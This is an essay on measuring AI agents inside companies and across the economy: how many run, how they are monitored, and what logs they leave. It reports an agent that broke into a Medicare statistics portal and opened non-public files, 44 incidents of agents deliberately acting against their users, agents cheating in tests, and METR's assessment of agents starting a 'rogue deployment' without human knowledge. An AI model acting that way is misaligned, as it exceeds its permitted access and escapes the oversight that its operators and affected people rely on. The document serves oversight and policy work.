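The broadest outside assessment of agents inside AI companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would be missing even from the company's own count. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down.

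Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

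METR assessed companies rather than single models, which suits measuring deployment. An assessment tied to a model's release can miss months of earlier internal use, and it never happens if the company doesn't release the model.

The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits and additions in response. But the companies had a lot of control over the evidence, because each could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its information, without METR announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the assessment and withdrew. If companies with embarrassing records are more likely to withdraw, the ones that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

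Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to those conclusions is missing. A company could still have removed the number of agents it runs without the report mentioning it, if METR reasonably decided that the number didn't affect its view of the risk.

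METR is unusually open about its dependence on good relations with the companies. It acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

### What the public learned about usage, permissions and review

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents did "significant engineering work" at AI companies. When progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding existing software, agents completed projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. METR's executive summary does not give the number of agents at any company, a breakdown of their permissions or the share of their activity that a person reviewed.

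The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Nobody outside the companies can turn this count into a rate, because they don't know how many agents were running. The count also isn't limited to events inside the four companies, because METR took incidents from public documents and its own tests, in which some agents cheated, as well as from the companies' private reports. A company that searched its logs carefully and told METR everything would have added more incidents than one that didn't look.

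Publishing the share of activity that no person reviewed would have required a common definition of review. Suppose agents at one company complete 1,000 coding sessions in a day. Engineers read the finished code from 900 of them, but read the full record of what the agent did in only ten. The company could truthfully say that people reviewed 90% of the sessions or 1%. Two companies with identical habits would therefore report very different figures if they chose different definitions.

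### What Anthropic's 30,000 agents include

Anthropic published a count of its agents in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power.

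The published figure excludes agents on the company's other platforms and agents doing other kinds of work, and there may be many of these. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take part in Slack chats and schedule meetings. The total for the whole company must therefore be higher than 30,000, but the published figure doesn't show by how much. The total would also depend on whether Anthropic counts sub-agents separately.

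"At any one time" means that the figure counts agents running simultaneously, not all the agents that run in a day. If each agent ran for ten minutes and was then replaced by another, 30,000 at a time would mean 4.3 million agents a day. If each ran for the whole month, it would mean 30,000 agents in all of August. The count would be the same in both cases, although the second would be far more worrying in terms of how long agents run unattended.

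Wilmers and colleagues, who studied Anthropic from the inside, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock would work about 5 million hours a week. For that to be six times the employees' hours, Anthropic would need about 21,000 employees working 40 hours a week. If it has far fewer, then either non-interactive agents, which the published turn lengths leave out, do much of the work on the platform, or the two studies count an agent's hours differently.

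Anthropic also gave figures on oversight. An automated monitor checks every action by these agents before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second automated system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. At that rate, it examines 50 to 100 million a week, and about one in every one or two million reaches a person this way.

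Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, so people review some of the rest, but they can't be reading all of it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and they found employees building tools to monitor agents instead. The share of work that a person reviews is between one in a million and all of it, a range too wide to be very useful.

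The units are also unclear. A billion decisions a month is about 230 million a week, so 50 to 100 million transcripts would contain an average of only two to five decisions each, which is very few for an agent doing research. A transcript may be a fragment of a longer job, or the second system may cover many agents that the first figure leaves out. Without a definition of a transcript, readers can't convert the number of flagged transcripts into a share of agents or sessions.

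Another September figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the definition, under which the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure is a share of the work, not of the agents. "Supervises" could mean anything from checking every result to reading a weekly summary.

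### The Medicare portal: 83 days from action to notice

Outsiders can't easily check how much of an agent's work a company reviews, but they can sometimes check how long the company took to notice a problem. In a June 2026 test, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. It got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

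Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline of the breach from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages released in November. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

| Interval | Dates in Australian time | Length |
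|---|---|---|
| Action to discovery | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| Discovery to notification | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Notification to somebody reading it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Reading to confirmation | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The documents show only that OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, so the first two lengths are limits. If OpenAI found it on 1 August, for example, discovery took 43 days and notification took 40. The total is 83 days whenever OpenAI found the breach.

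Measuring the time to discovery requires the agent's log, showing the time and destination site of each tool call, and a record of when a monitor or a person first recognised the problem. The company also has to keep the agent's log long enough. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would probably never have found this breach. The portal's server log could confirm the time of the intrusion, but it might show only an unusual visitor without identifying OpenAI. Services Australia used its own logs in September to check whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email didn't mention.

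Measuring the time to notification requires a different kind of record, a case file showing when someone first reported the event internally, confirmed it, decided to tell the victim and sent the message. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A case file would show whether the 29 days were spent investigating or waiting for a decision.

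A company can easily move the starting point of the second interval. A ministerial staffer's email from September quotes news reports that OpenAI would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the six days start only when the company decides that an incident is ready, it could investigate for a month and still meet its target. Counting from the first internal report would prevent this.

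There were two delays on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the message until a daily check the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. A short time to notification therefore doesn't show that the people who need to act know about a breach. A useful record would include when the victim acknowledged the message.

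### What the Australian inquiry added

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) had earlier quoted the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

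OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched old records after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The search was still under way in October, using about 7,000 specialised chips to examine around 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search would cover agents' tests back to November 2025.

A search like this can make a company's time to discovery look worse just as its detection improves. Suppose a company has found three incidents, each one day after it happened. It then searches a year of old logs and finds four more, each about 200 days old, which raises its median time to discovery from one day to about 200. A company that never searched would still report one day, because undiscovered incidents aren't counted. Companies should therefore report which logs they have searched and how far back,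 and group incidents by the month in which they happened.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It could publish both delays for each organisation without naming it, so the public would know whether 83 days was typical. The Australian government was considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days.

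### More detail for assessors, less for everyone else

METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by the end of November. On 5 November METR published a review of Anthropic alone, mostly about how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the central estimate at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

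METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. This confidential access let it compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal evidence. It judged that the public report "overall understates" how much progress had sped up, which readers could not have learned from that report alone. In informal polls that METR saw, staff estimated that they worked up to 12 times as fast with the newest model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because a speedup for one person doesn't mean the whole company speeds up as much.

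But outsiders can check very little of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's statement that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from a report of about 100 pages. METR says the public must now rely on its judgement more than is ideal. That judgement is more credible because METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Other researchers still can't repeat the calculation.

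Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable argument for hiding how the company trains its models, but a much weaker one for hiding the number of agents, their permissions or the share of their work that people review. Anthropic itself has published the 30,000 figure, so it evidently doesn't consider a count of agents too dangerous to release.

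Anthropic's own figures have the opposite weakness. They are public and the company plans to update them, but it chose what to count and did the counting itself. It also acknowledges that there is no standard method for counting agents. If Google announced that it was running 60,000 agents, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had more than Anthropic or had merely included sub-agents and agents on a second platform.

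Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measures, which could combine the two approaches. METR says that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Before the work starts, a company and its assessor could agree on a few figures that the assessor will publish whatever they turn out to be, such as the number of agents with write access to production and the longest time any of them has run without human input. The company could still redact its training methods.

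## The records that providers and deployers would need to keep

A company can report how long its agents run without human input only if its software records when people give that input. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping such records. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how, and proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get it.

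An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's outputs, such as a line in the header of a request to a bank. It can show that an agent is involved, or which one. It can come with an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions and user, and shows whether another agent started it. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can, for example, pause a large payment until the user confirms it. Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs, including tool calls, and details such as how long it has been running.

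A company can monitor agents' actions without storing them, which matters to customers who don't want anyone to keep their data. But monitoring catches only what looks wrong at the time. If the company keeps a log, investigators can search it months later for something nobody had thought to check.

Chan and colleagues wanted more research on feasibility and privacy before companies adopted these measures. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommended that governments support standards for agent identifiers, including a way to show which developer is accountable.

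All three measures now exist in some form. Microsoft's Entra gives agents their own identities, and Claude Code's automated check is a kind of real-time monitoring. Claude Code can also export detailed logs, and so can OpenAI's Codex, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Claude Code now logs the type, running time and number of tool calls of each sub-agent that finishes.

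But these records mostly stay within one company, so they would not have told Hugging Face whose agents had broken in.

### Choosing the smallest set of fields

Many published figures have the same few gaps. Microsoft's registry can list one agent twice, and Anthropic can't tell which of its million sampled tool calls came from the same agent, so both need an identifier for each agent that stays the same wherever the agent appears. The registry and the published turn lengths don't show when a person last gave input. Vendors' surveys rely on executives' estimates of the number of agents, and download counts don't show whether any agent used the tool.

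Other figures don't link related events. Studies of credentials counted keys and servers but didn't identify which agents used them. Approval rates don't link an action to the stored rule that allowed it, and revert rates don't link a repair to the harm caused by the original change. Anthropic's sample also mixes real actions with tests.

To keep the set small, we can include a field only if at least one of the measures is impossible to calculate without it. Prompts, replies, the model's reasoning and the cost of each request all fail this test, although developers have good reasons to keep them for finding faults. Eight groups of fields remain:

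| Field | Who can record it | Measure it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, parent agent and session identifiers | Product developer, identity system | Number of agents, and every share of agents |
| Responsible organisation | Deployer, identity system | Agents per organisation, time to notify a victim |
| Credential type, scope, issue date and expiry | Identity system, or the service that issued the credential | Agents with lasting credentials, credential age, permission use |
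| Start, stop and last human input | Product developer, plus the deployer for reviews elsewhere | Turn length, unattended time |
| Tool and effect class | Product developer for the tool, deployer or service for the effect | Agents that take consequential actions |
| Decision source | Product developer | Share of actions that a person approved |
| Outcome and rollback link | Deployer, service acted upon | Rollback rate, remaining loss |
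| Test or production | Deployer | All of them, by excluding tests |

The effect class could have three values: reading, making a change that is easy to undo, and taking a consequential action. The deployer could assign a class to each tool when connecting it, so every use of the bank's payment tool would count as consequential. This would misclassify some calls, but a deployer that knows what it has backed up should make fewer mistakes than a model that is given only the requests.

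Model providers don't appear in the table because others are better placed to record each field. They can still supply start and stop times and tool calls where a product developer keeps no records, and their logs are useful for checking other companies' records.

### What OpenTelemetry and Claude Code already record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets software from different companies record its activity in a common format. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. Spans can sit inside other spans, so a tool call appears within the work that led to it. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, explains that the standard had spans for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent until OpenTelemetry wrote conventions for AI.

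OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. Every record of an agent's invocation must name the operation and the AI provider, but the agent's identifier, name and version and the conversation's identifier are required only where they apply or are available. OpenTelemetry neither requires nor recommends any attributes on credentials, approvals or rollbacks for these records. In April 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status, meaning they could change.

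If a company turns on telemetry export, Claude Code uses OpenTelemetry to send the data to the company's own systems, not to Anthropic. Anthropic says that agents built with its software kit produce the same data, so the wholesaler's invoice agent could too. The next table compares both with the proposed fields. An "optional label" is a value that the deployer can attach to all its records.

| Field | OpenTelemetry, for invoking an agent | Claude Code |
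|---|---|---|
| Agent, parent and session | Covered where available | Session covered, link to parent agent optional |
| Responsible organisation | Optional label | Covered for users signed in with a Claude account, otherwise an optional label |
| Credential type, scope, issue date and expiry | Absent | Absent |
| Start and stop | Covered | Covered |
| Last human input | Absent | Partly covered |
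| Tool | Covered by a separate operation | Covered, but many names hidden by default |
| Effect class | Absent | Absent |
| Decision source | Absent | Partly covered |
| Outcome | Errors | Success or error |
| Rollback link | Absent | Absent, but commit numbers are optional |
| Test or production | Optional label | Optional label |

A record can include an agent identifier without showing how many agents are running. OpenTelemetry defines this identifier only as the agent's unique identifier, which leaves unclear whether the wholesaler's forty running copies need forty identifiers or share one. Honeycomb, another vendor, advises developers to give each sub-agent its own name and to have the agent that calls it record the handover. This would distinguish the sub-agent that reads invoices from the one that pays them, but forty copies of the payment sub-agent could still share a name.

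Human input is also hard to identify. Anthropic explains that Claude Code logs a "user prompt" when somebody submits a prompt, but also when the software starts a turn by itself. A separate counter records how long people spend typing and reading, but not what they did. Jellyfish Research, which used this telemetry to study supervision, could not distinguish a user who interrupted the agent from one who gave it more information.

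The decision source can be equally ambiguous. Claude Code records `config` when a company's policy, a personal rule, the permission mode or an approval from earlier in the session allowed the action, or when the tool is always safe. The record doesn't show which of these applied. Claude Code also records `config` when the permission prompt fails. In sessions that run through Anthropic's software kit, `user_permanent` covers both the click on "don't ask again" and every later action that the resulting rule allows.

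The default record names most tools that a company connects through MCP only as `mcp_tool`, so an auditor couldn't tell a payment from a request for the account balance. The company can switch on more detailed records, but these include the tool's inputs, so it would have to store account numbers and amounts to find out that a payment took place.

Claude Code also attributes its actions to the developer who started the session, because it doesn't normally act under its own account. If the developer uses an API key or reaches Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the standard record contains only identifiers for the installation and the session. Counting the accounts in these logs would therefore give the number of people or installations rather than the number of agents.

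Companies can use the same format and still mean different things by a number. OpenTelemetry's count of input tokens includes text that the provider has cached, while Claude Code's excludes it. The proposed fields don't include tokens, but "last human input" could easily be inconsistent too if one company counted automated messages as human input and another didn't.

### Why separate totals are not enough

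Suppose all these fields existed and each party published an accurate total. Of ten million agents, 30% hold persistent credentials, 20% run unattended and 5% take consequential actions. A regulator wants to know how many agents fall into all three groups, because those agents could do the most damage before anyone noticed.

| Group | Agents |
|---|---|
| Hold persistent credentials | 3,000,000 |
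| Run unattended | 2,000,000 |
| Take consequential actions | 500,000 |
| Do all three | Between 0 and 500,000 |

The answer can't exceed 500,000, the size of the smallest group, and it reaches that number if every agent that takes consequential actions also holds a persistent credential and runs unattended. If a person watches each of those 500,000 agents, the answer is zero. In general, for N agents and groups of size A, B and C:

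largest possible overlap = the smallest of A, B and C

smallest possible overlap = A + B + C − 2N, or zero if this is negative

Multiplying the percentages gives 0.3% of the agents, or 30,000, but this assumes that the three properties are independent, which they probably aren't. A firm that wants its agent to pay invoices overnight has to give it a credential that works overnight, so the true number could be far higher.

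Counts of the agents in both groups of each pair would help, but they wouldn't be enough to determine how many are in all three. If 600,000 agents held a persistent credential and ran unattended, 150,000 held such a credential and took consequential actions, and 100,000 ran unattended and took consequential actions, the number doing all three could still be anything from zero to 100,000.

Each agent therefore needs the same identifier in all the records. If a researcher linked the records for a random sample of 10,000 of the ten million agents and found 30 that did all three, they could estimate the total at 30,000, with a likely range of about 20,000 to 43,000. This estimate would be much more informative than three exact but separate totals for all ten million agents.

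The records also need to show when each permission and level of supervision applied. An agent might have held a permanent bank token in March and run unattended in June, after somebody had revoked the token. Records for the year without times would place it in all the groups, even though it was never dangerous in this way.

### A duplicate payment, from request to refund

The wholesaler's agent can show what linked records would look like. On a Friday afternoon, a clerk tells it to pay the week's invoices. On Saturday, a supplier emails a reminder with an invoice that the firm has already paid, and the agent pays it again. The agent's bank token is 14 months old, has no expiry date and works for payments of any size.

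| Time | Event | Recorded by | Main contents of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:40 | The clerk types her instruction | Product developer | Agent 7, session 118, human input |
| Saturday, 09:15 | The supplier's email starts the agent | Product developer | Agent 7, session 118, automatic start |
| Saturday, 09:17 | A sub-agent orders a payment of €2,400 | Product developer | Action 5512, agent 7c, parent agent 7, payment tool, consequential, allowed by a stored rule from 3 March, production |
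| Saturday, 09:17 | The bank makes the payment | Bank | Token 31, action 5512, completed |
| Monday, 10:05 | The clerk notices and asks for the money back | Deployer | Rollback of action 5512 attempted |
| Tuesday of the following week | The supplier returns €2,400, and the bank charges €15 | Deployer | Rollback of action 5512 completed, remaining loss €15 |

The agent had been unattended for 16 hours and 37 minutes when it made the payment, and the firm took just over two days to notice. The payment counts as a consequential action that no person approved at the time, and the rollback counts as successful. The agent belongs in the group of agents that do all three things the regulator is worried about.

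The bank's entry can include the action number only if the agent's software sends it with the payment, much as Chan and colleagues suggest for agent identifiers. Without that number, somebody would have to match the two entries by time and amount, which is difficult if forty copies of the agent are paying invoices at once.

The other links matter just as much. If the software recorded the supplier's email as human input, the measured unattended time would fall to two minutes. Without the parent's identifier, the payment would seem to come from an agent that had existed for only a few seconds. If the refund weren't linked to action 5512, the wholesaler's accounts would show only €2,400 arriving from a supplier, and the payment would still count as a success.

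If the wholesaler had built the agent with Anthropic's software kit, the default telemetry could mislead an auditor. It would log a user prompt on Saturday morning, followed by a successful call to `mcp_tool` with the decision source `user_permanent`. The auditor could reasonably conclude that someone at the firm had instructed the agent that morning and approved what it did, although the office was empty.

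### Storage costs

The proposed fields are small, which weakens the objection that recording all of agents' many tool calls would be expensive. If each record were a kilobyte and the wholesaler's agent made ten tool calls for each of its 2,000 payments on a Monday, the day's records would total 20 megabytes. Records of the billion or more decisions that Anthropic's internal monitor analysed in August would need only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The old records that OpenAI was searching in October took up about 50,000 times as much space.

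Content takes up most of the storage space. If a company chooses to log the contents of tool results, Claude Code cuts off each piece at 60 kilobytes by default, so one long document could take up as much space as 60 of the proposed records.

Companies could therefore keep the small records for years and delete the content after a few weeks. Claude Code deletes its transcripts from the user's computer after 30 days unless somebody changes the setting, which could be too soon for a breach like the one at the Medicare portal. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's effects may also appear after it has stopped running or the user has replaced it with another agent. They suggest recording more detail where the risk is higher. The wholesaler might keep a full record of every payment but only a daily total of the documents its agent read.

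### Sensitive content

Logs of agents' work can contain trade secrets, medical records and private messages, but counting agents doesn't require any of these. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that Claude Code already leaves out most content by default, and records prompts, replies and the details of tool calls only if a company turns those settings on. Claude Code still records the length of each prompt, when it was submitted and which session it belongs to.

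Records can be harmful even when they leave out the content. Claude Code's telemetry can include a user's email address, and a field for the last human input also shows when a clerk was at her desk. Young proposes that companies measure only groups above a minimum size, never individuals. One reason is that employees who feel watched may change how they use AI, which would make the data less reliable.

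Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: totals, records without names, and records that identify people. An outside researcher might need only totals, while an investigator tracing a particular payment could ask for records that identify people and explain why they were necessary. The public can learn from totals how many agents make payments unattended, without seeing the wholesaler's log.

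By 2024, some model providers had promised certain business customers not to log inputs or outputs. A provider could keep that promise and still count actions as it processes requests, storing only the totals. But nobody could later check those totals or link them to a deployer's records.

Replacing a name with a hash, a code calculated from the original text, offers limited protection. Claude Code uses hashes so that companies can count different plugins without recording their names. But Anthropic sends a hash of a company's settings only if the company opts in, because someone could recover short settings by hashing guesses until one matched. Someone could recover a supplier's name the same way. A random number for each supplier would be safer, provided that the wholesaler keeps the list matching numbers to names elsewhere.

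### False and missing records

A firm that wants to hide its unattended agents would find it easier to keep no logs than to alter them. Developers can switch off some of Claude Code's telemetry unless an administrator has locked the settings, and a project's own settings file can sometimes switch it off too. The agent then looks idle to anyone who relies on the logs.

Comparing two parties' records can reveal missing entries. If the bank made 2,004 payments with the agent's token on Monday and the product developer's log contains only 2,000, four payments are unexplained. Claude Code also records a number for each request to Anthropic. With tracing switched on, the deployer's records and Anthropic's can share a trace identifier too, though by default only when the software connects directly to Anthropic. If the deployer deleted an afternoon's records, Anthropic could then find the gap.

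Outside records can confirm only some of the fields in a product's log. A bank can confirm a payment's amount, time and token, but it has no record of whether a clerk or a stored rule approved the payment. Only the product's own log shows that, so an auditor would have to test the software, for example by letting a stored rule approve a harmless payment and checking that the log doesn't attribute the decision to a person.

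Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents without an identifier, which would give deployers a reason to use one. But an agent could avoid this by using the bank's website as a person would. If services accepted identifiers from only a few large companies, users might have to choose one of those companies' agents, even if it logged far more than necessary. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with voluntary standards and free software for adding identifiers, and limiting any requirement to high-risk services. For example, a bank could ask for an identifier when an agent makes a payment, but not when it checks an exchange rate.

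## From company records to a public estimate

To turn company records into a public estimate, a regulator or statistical office has to define what counts as an agent, choose a reporting period, remove duplicates, allow for unreported agents, and calculate a margin of error.

The definition has to specify the unit to be counted, because a total that adds one firm's configurations to another's running copies is meaningless. The regulator could ask every firm for both its number of configurations and the largest number of copies that ran at once.

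The reporting period matters because many agents exist for only a few minutes, so a count at noon on 30 September may be a tiny fraction of a count for the whole month. Counts taken at a single moment are easier to compare from year to year, but a firm that knows the date can revoke its agents' bank tokens the evening before to lower its count. The regulator could prevent this by picking the moment at random and announcing it afterwards, if firms' records include times.

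Suppose a regulator wants to know how many agents in one city can make payments. A registry lists 600 such agents. Companies' network logs, which record traffic between their computers and outside services, show 500. Of these agents, 200 appear in both sources.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the two lists | 1,100 entries |
| Remove duplicates | 900 agents |
| Add an estimate of the agents on neither list | 1,500 agents |
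| Work out the margin of error | About 1,370 to 1,630 |

### Estimating how many agents are on neither list

The 1,500 comes from capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the biologists probably marked about 40% of all the fish. In the city, the registry corresponds to the first catch and the network logs to the second. Of the 500 agents in the logs, 200 (40%) are in the registry, so the registry's 600 agents should be about 40% of the total:

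600 × 500 / 200 = 1,500

The same result follows from probabilities. If there are n agents, and each has a chance p₁ of being on the first list and p₂ of being on the second, we expect n × p₁ agents on the first, n × p₂ on the second and n × p₁ × p₂ on both. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives n.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the basic version. The population must not change between the two counts, every individual must have the same chance of being caught, the two lists must be independent, and they must be matched without errors.

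Agents could easily violate all four. Firms create and delete agents every day, so both lists have to cover the same period. If 50 of the 200 matches were missed because the registry and the logs used different identifiers, the estimate would rise to 600 × 500 / 150, or 2,000. The lists are probably not independent either, because a careful IT department is likely to both register its agents and monitor its network. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

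Unequal chances of being caught can have the same effect. Suppose the city really has 2,200 payment agents, and those on employees' laptops are much harder to find than those on company servers:

| Where the agents run | Agents | In the registry | In the network logs | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company servers | 1,000 | 500 | 380 | 190 |
| Employees' laptops | 1,200 | 100 | 120 | 10 |
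| Total | 2,200 | 600 | 500 | 200 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 1,500, which is 700 too low. The true number is also far outside the margin of error, because that margin covers only chance variation in how much the lists overlap, not errors caused by false assumptions.

If the regulator knows where each listed agent runs, it can estimate the two groups separately. That gives 500 × 380 / 190 = 1,000 for the servers and 100 × 120 / 10 = 1,200 for the laptops, and both are correct. But the laptop estimate depends on only ten matches, and with seven it would have been about 1,700.

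Separate estimates don't help with agents that have no chance of being on either list. If another 1,000 agents ran on home computers that no registry or company network covers, the lists, their overlap and the estimate would all stay the same. A third list, such as banks' records of the tokens that agents use, could show that the first two overlap more than they would by chance. It would also include some of the agents missing from the first two, but others could be missing from all three.

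### What random audits add

The regulator can make a better second list by inspecting firms at random. If the lists are independent, capture-recapture works even if just one of them has the same chance of catching every agent. The registry can therefore cover servers more completely than laptops without biasing the result, provided the inspections are equally likely to find agents on both.

Suppose inspectors visit a random tenth of the city's firms and find every payment agent there, on servers and laptops alike. On average they would find 100 agents on servers, 50 of them registered, and 120 on laptops, ten of them registered:

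600 × 220 / 60 = 2,200

This is the right answer, and inspectors didn't need to know that laptops were the problem. But with only 60 matches, the margin of error would run from about 1,800 to 2,600, and wider still if a few firms had most of the agents. The regulator could reduce that problem by inspecting all of the largest firms and a random sample of the rest.

An audit would also include agents that use an open model on a firm's own machines, which no model provider can see. It would still miss agents that a firm hides from the inspectors and those that people run at home.

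Random audits are much less useful for finding rare practices. If one firm in 1,000 lets an agent move large sums unsupervised, a random inspection of 100 firms has only about a 10% chance of finding one. If inspectors find none, the true share could still be as high as 3% of firms. The regulator would do better to visit more of the firms where the practice is likely, such as banks, and give each of those visits less weight when calculating the total.

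### Publishing totals without exposing companies

The regulator has to publish its estimates without revealing what any particular company does. One way is to set a minimum group size, as Anthropic does when it leaves out clusters with too few customers.

A minimum group size doesn't always keep a firm's figure private. If the regulator publishes a total for 12 firms in August and for the same 12 plus a newcomer in September, and nothing else has changed, anyone can subtract the first total from the second to get the newcomer's figure. A total can also reveal the approximate figure of a very large firm, even in a group that meets the minimum. If 12 firms have 105,000 agents and one of them has 100,000, the total is within 5% of that firm's number.

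Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each figure before publication. It guarantees that including or excluding any one firm changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The regulator chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means more privacy and more noise. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so a reader can infer very little from the published number about whether a particular firm is in the data.

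For a count of firms, the regulator can draw noise with an average size of 1/ε from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve. Here that average is 10, and the published count will be within 30 of the true one 95% of the time. The next table compares the two methods for a common use of agents and a rare one.

| What the firms let agents do | Firms | Published with a minimum of ten firms | Published with noise, 95% of the time |
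|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices | 40,000 | 40,000 | 39,970 to 40,030 |
| Move large sums between banks unsupervised | 3 | Nothing | −27 to 33 |

The noise is less than 0.1% of the total for invoices, but for the bank transfers it is large enough that readers couldn't tell whether zero, three or 20 firms did this. Better software wouldn't solve this problem, because differential privacy protects each firm by making three firms hard to distinguish from two, and an early warning about a dangerous practice depends on that distinction.

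The regulator could choose a larger ε. At ε = 3, the published count would be within one of the true count about 95% of the time, but it could change a reader's odds that a particular bank was in the data by a factor of up to 20.

Counting agents instead of firms requires far more noise, because the noise has to hide the largest firm's contribution to the total. If the regulator counted at most 1,000 agents per firm, the noise would have to be 1,000 times as large, so the total could be off by 30,000. That is a small error for a country with ten million agents. But the limit would also leave out 99,000 of the agents at a firm that has 100,000.

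Frequent publication also weakens the protection. If the regulator published the number of banks every week for a year with fresh noise each time, and the number stayed at three, a reader could average the 52 figures and usually get within four of the true number. The regulator would have to add more noise or publish less often.

Rare and dangerous uses therefore need to be reported differently. Firms could report them confidentially to an authority that can act, such as a central bank, while the public learns only that fewer than ten firms use agents in this way. Even that limited disclosure would show that the practice exists, which neither column of the table does.

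### Which laws already require records

The European Union's AI Act includes duties to keep logs, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems and have yet to take effect. According to National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore be covered, but the wholesaler's invoice agent probably isn't.

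The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing their faces with a reference database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. These requirements resemble two of the proposed fields for agents, the start and stop times and the decision source, so there is a legal precedent for requiring those fields. For other high-risk systems, a log could meet the requirements without showing when a person last gave input.

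Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In this law, "provider" usually means the company that puts the system on the market, so for an agent it would often be the product developer rather than the company that runs the model. Six months of logs would have covered the 83 days of the Medicare breach, but would not have been enough for OpenAI's search of tests going back to November 2025.

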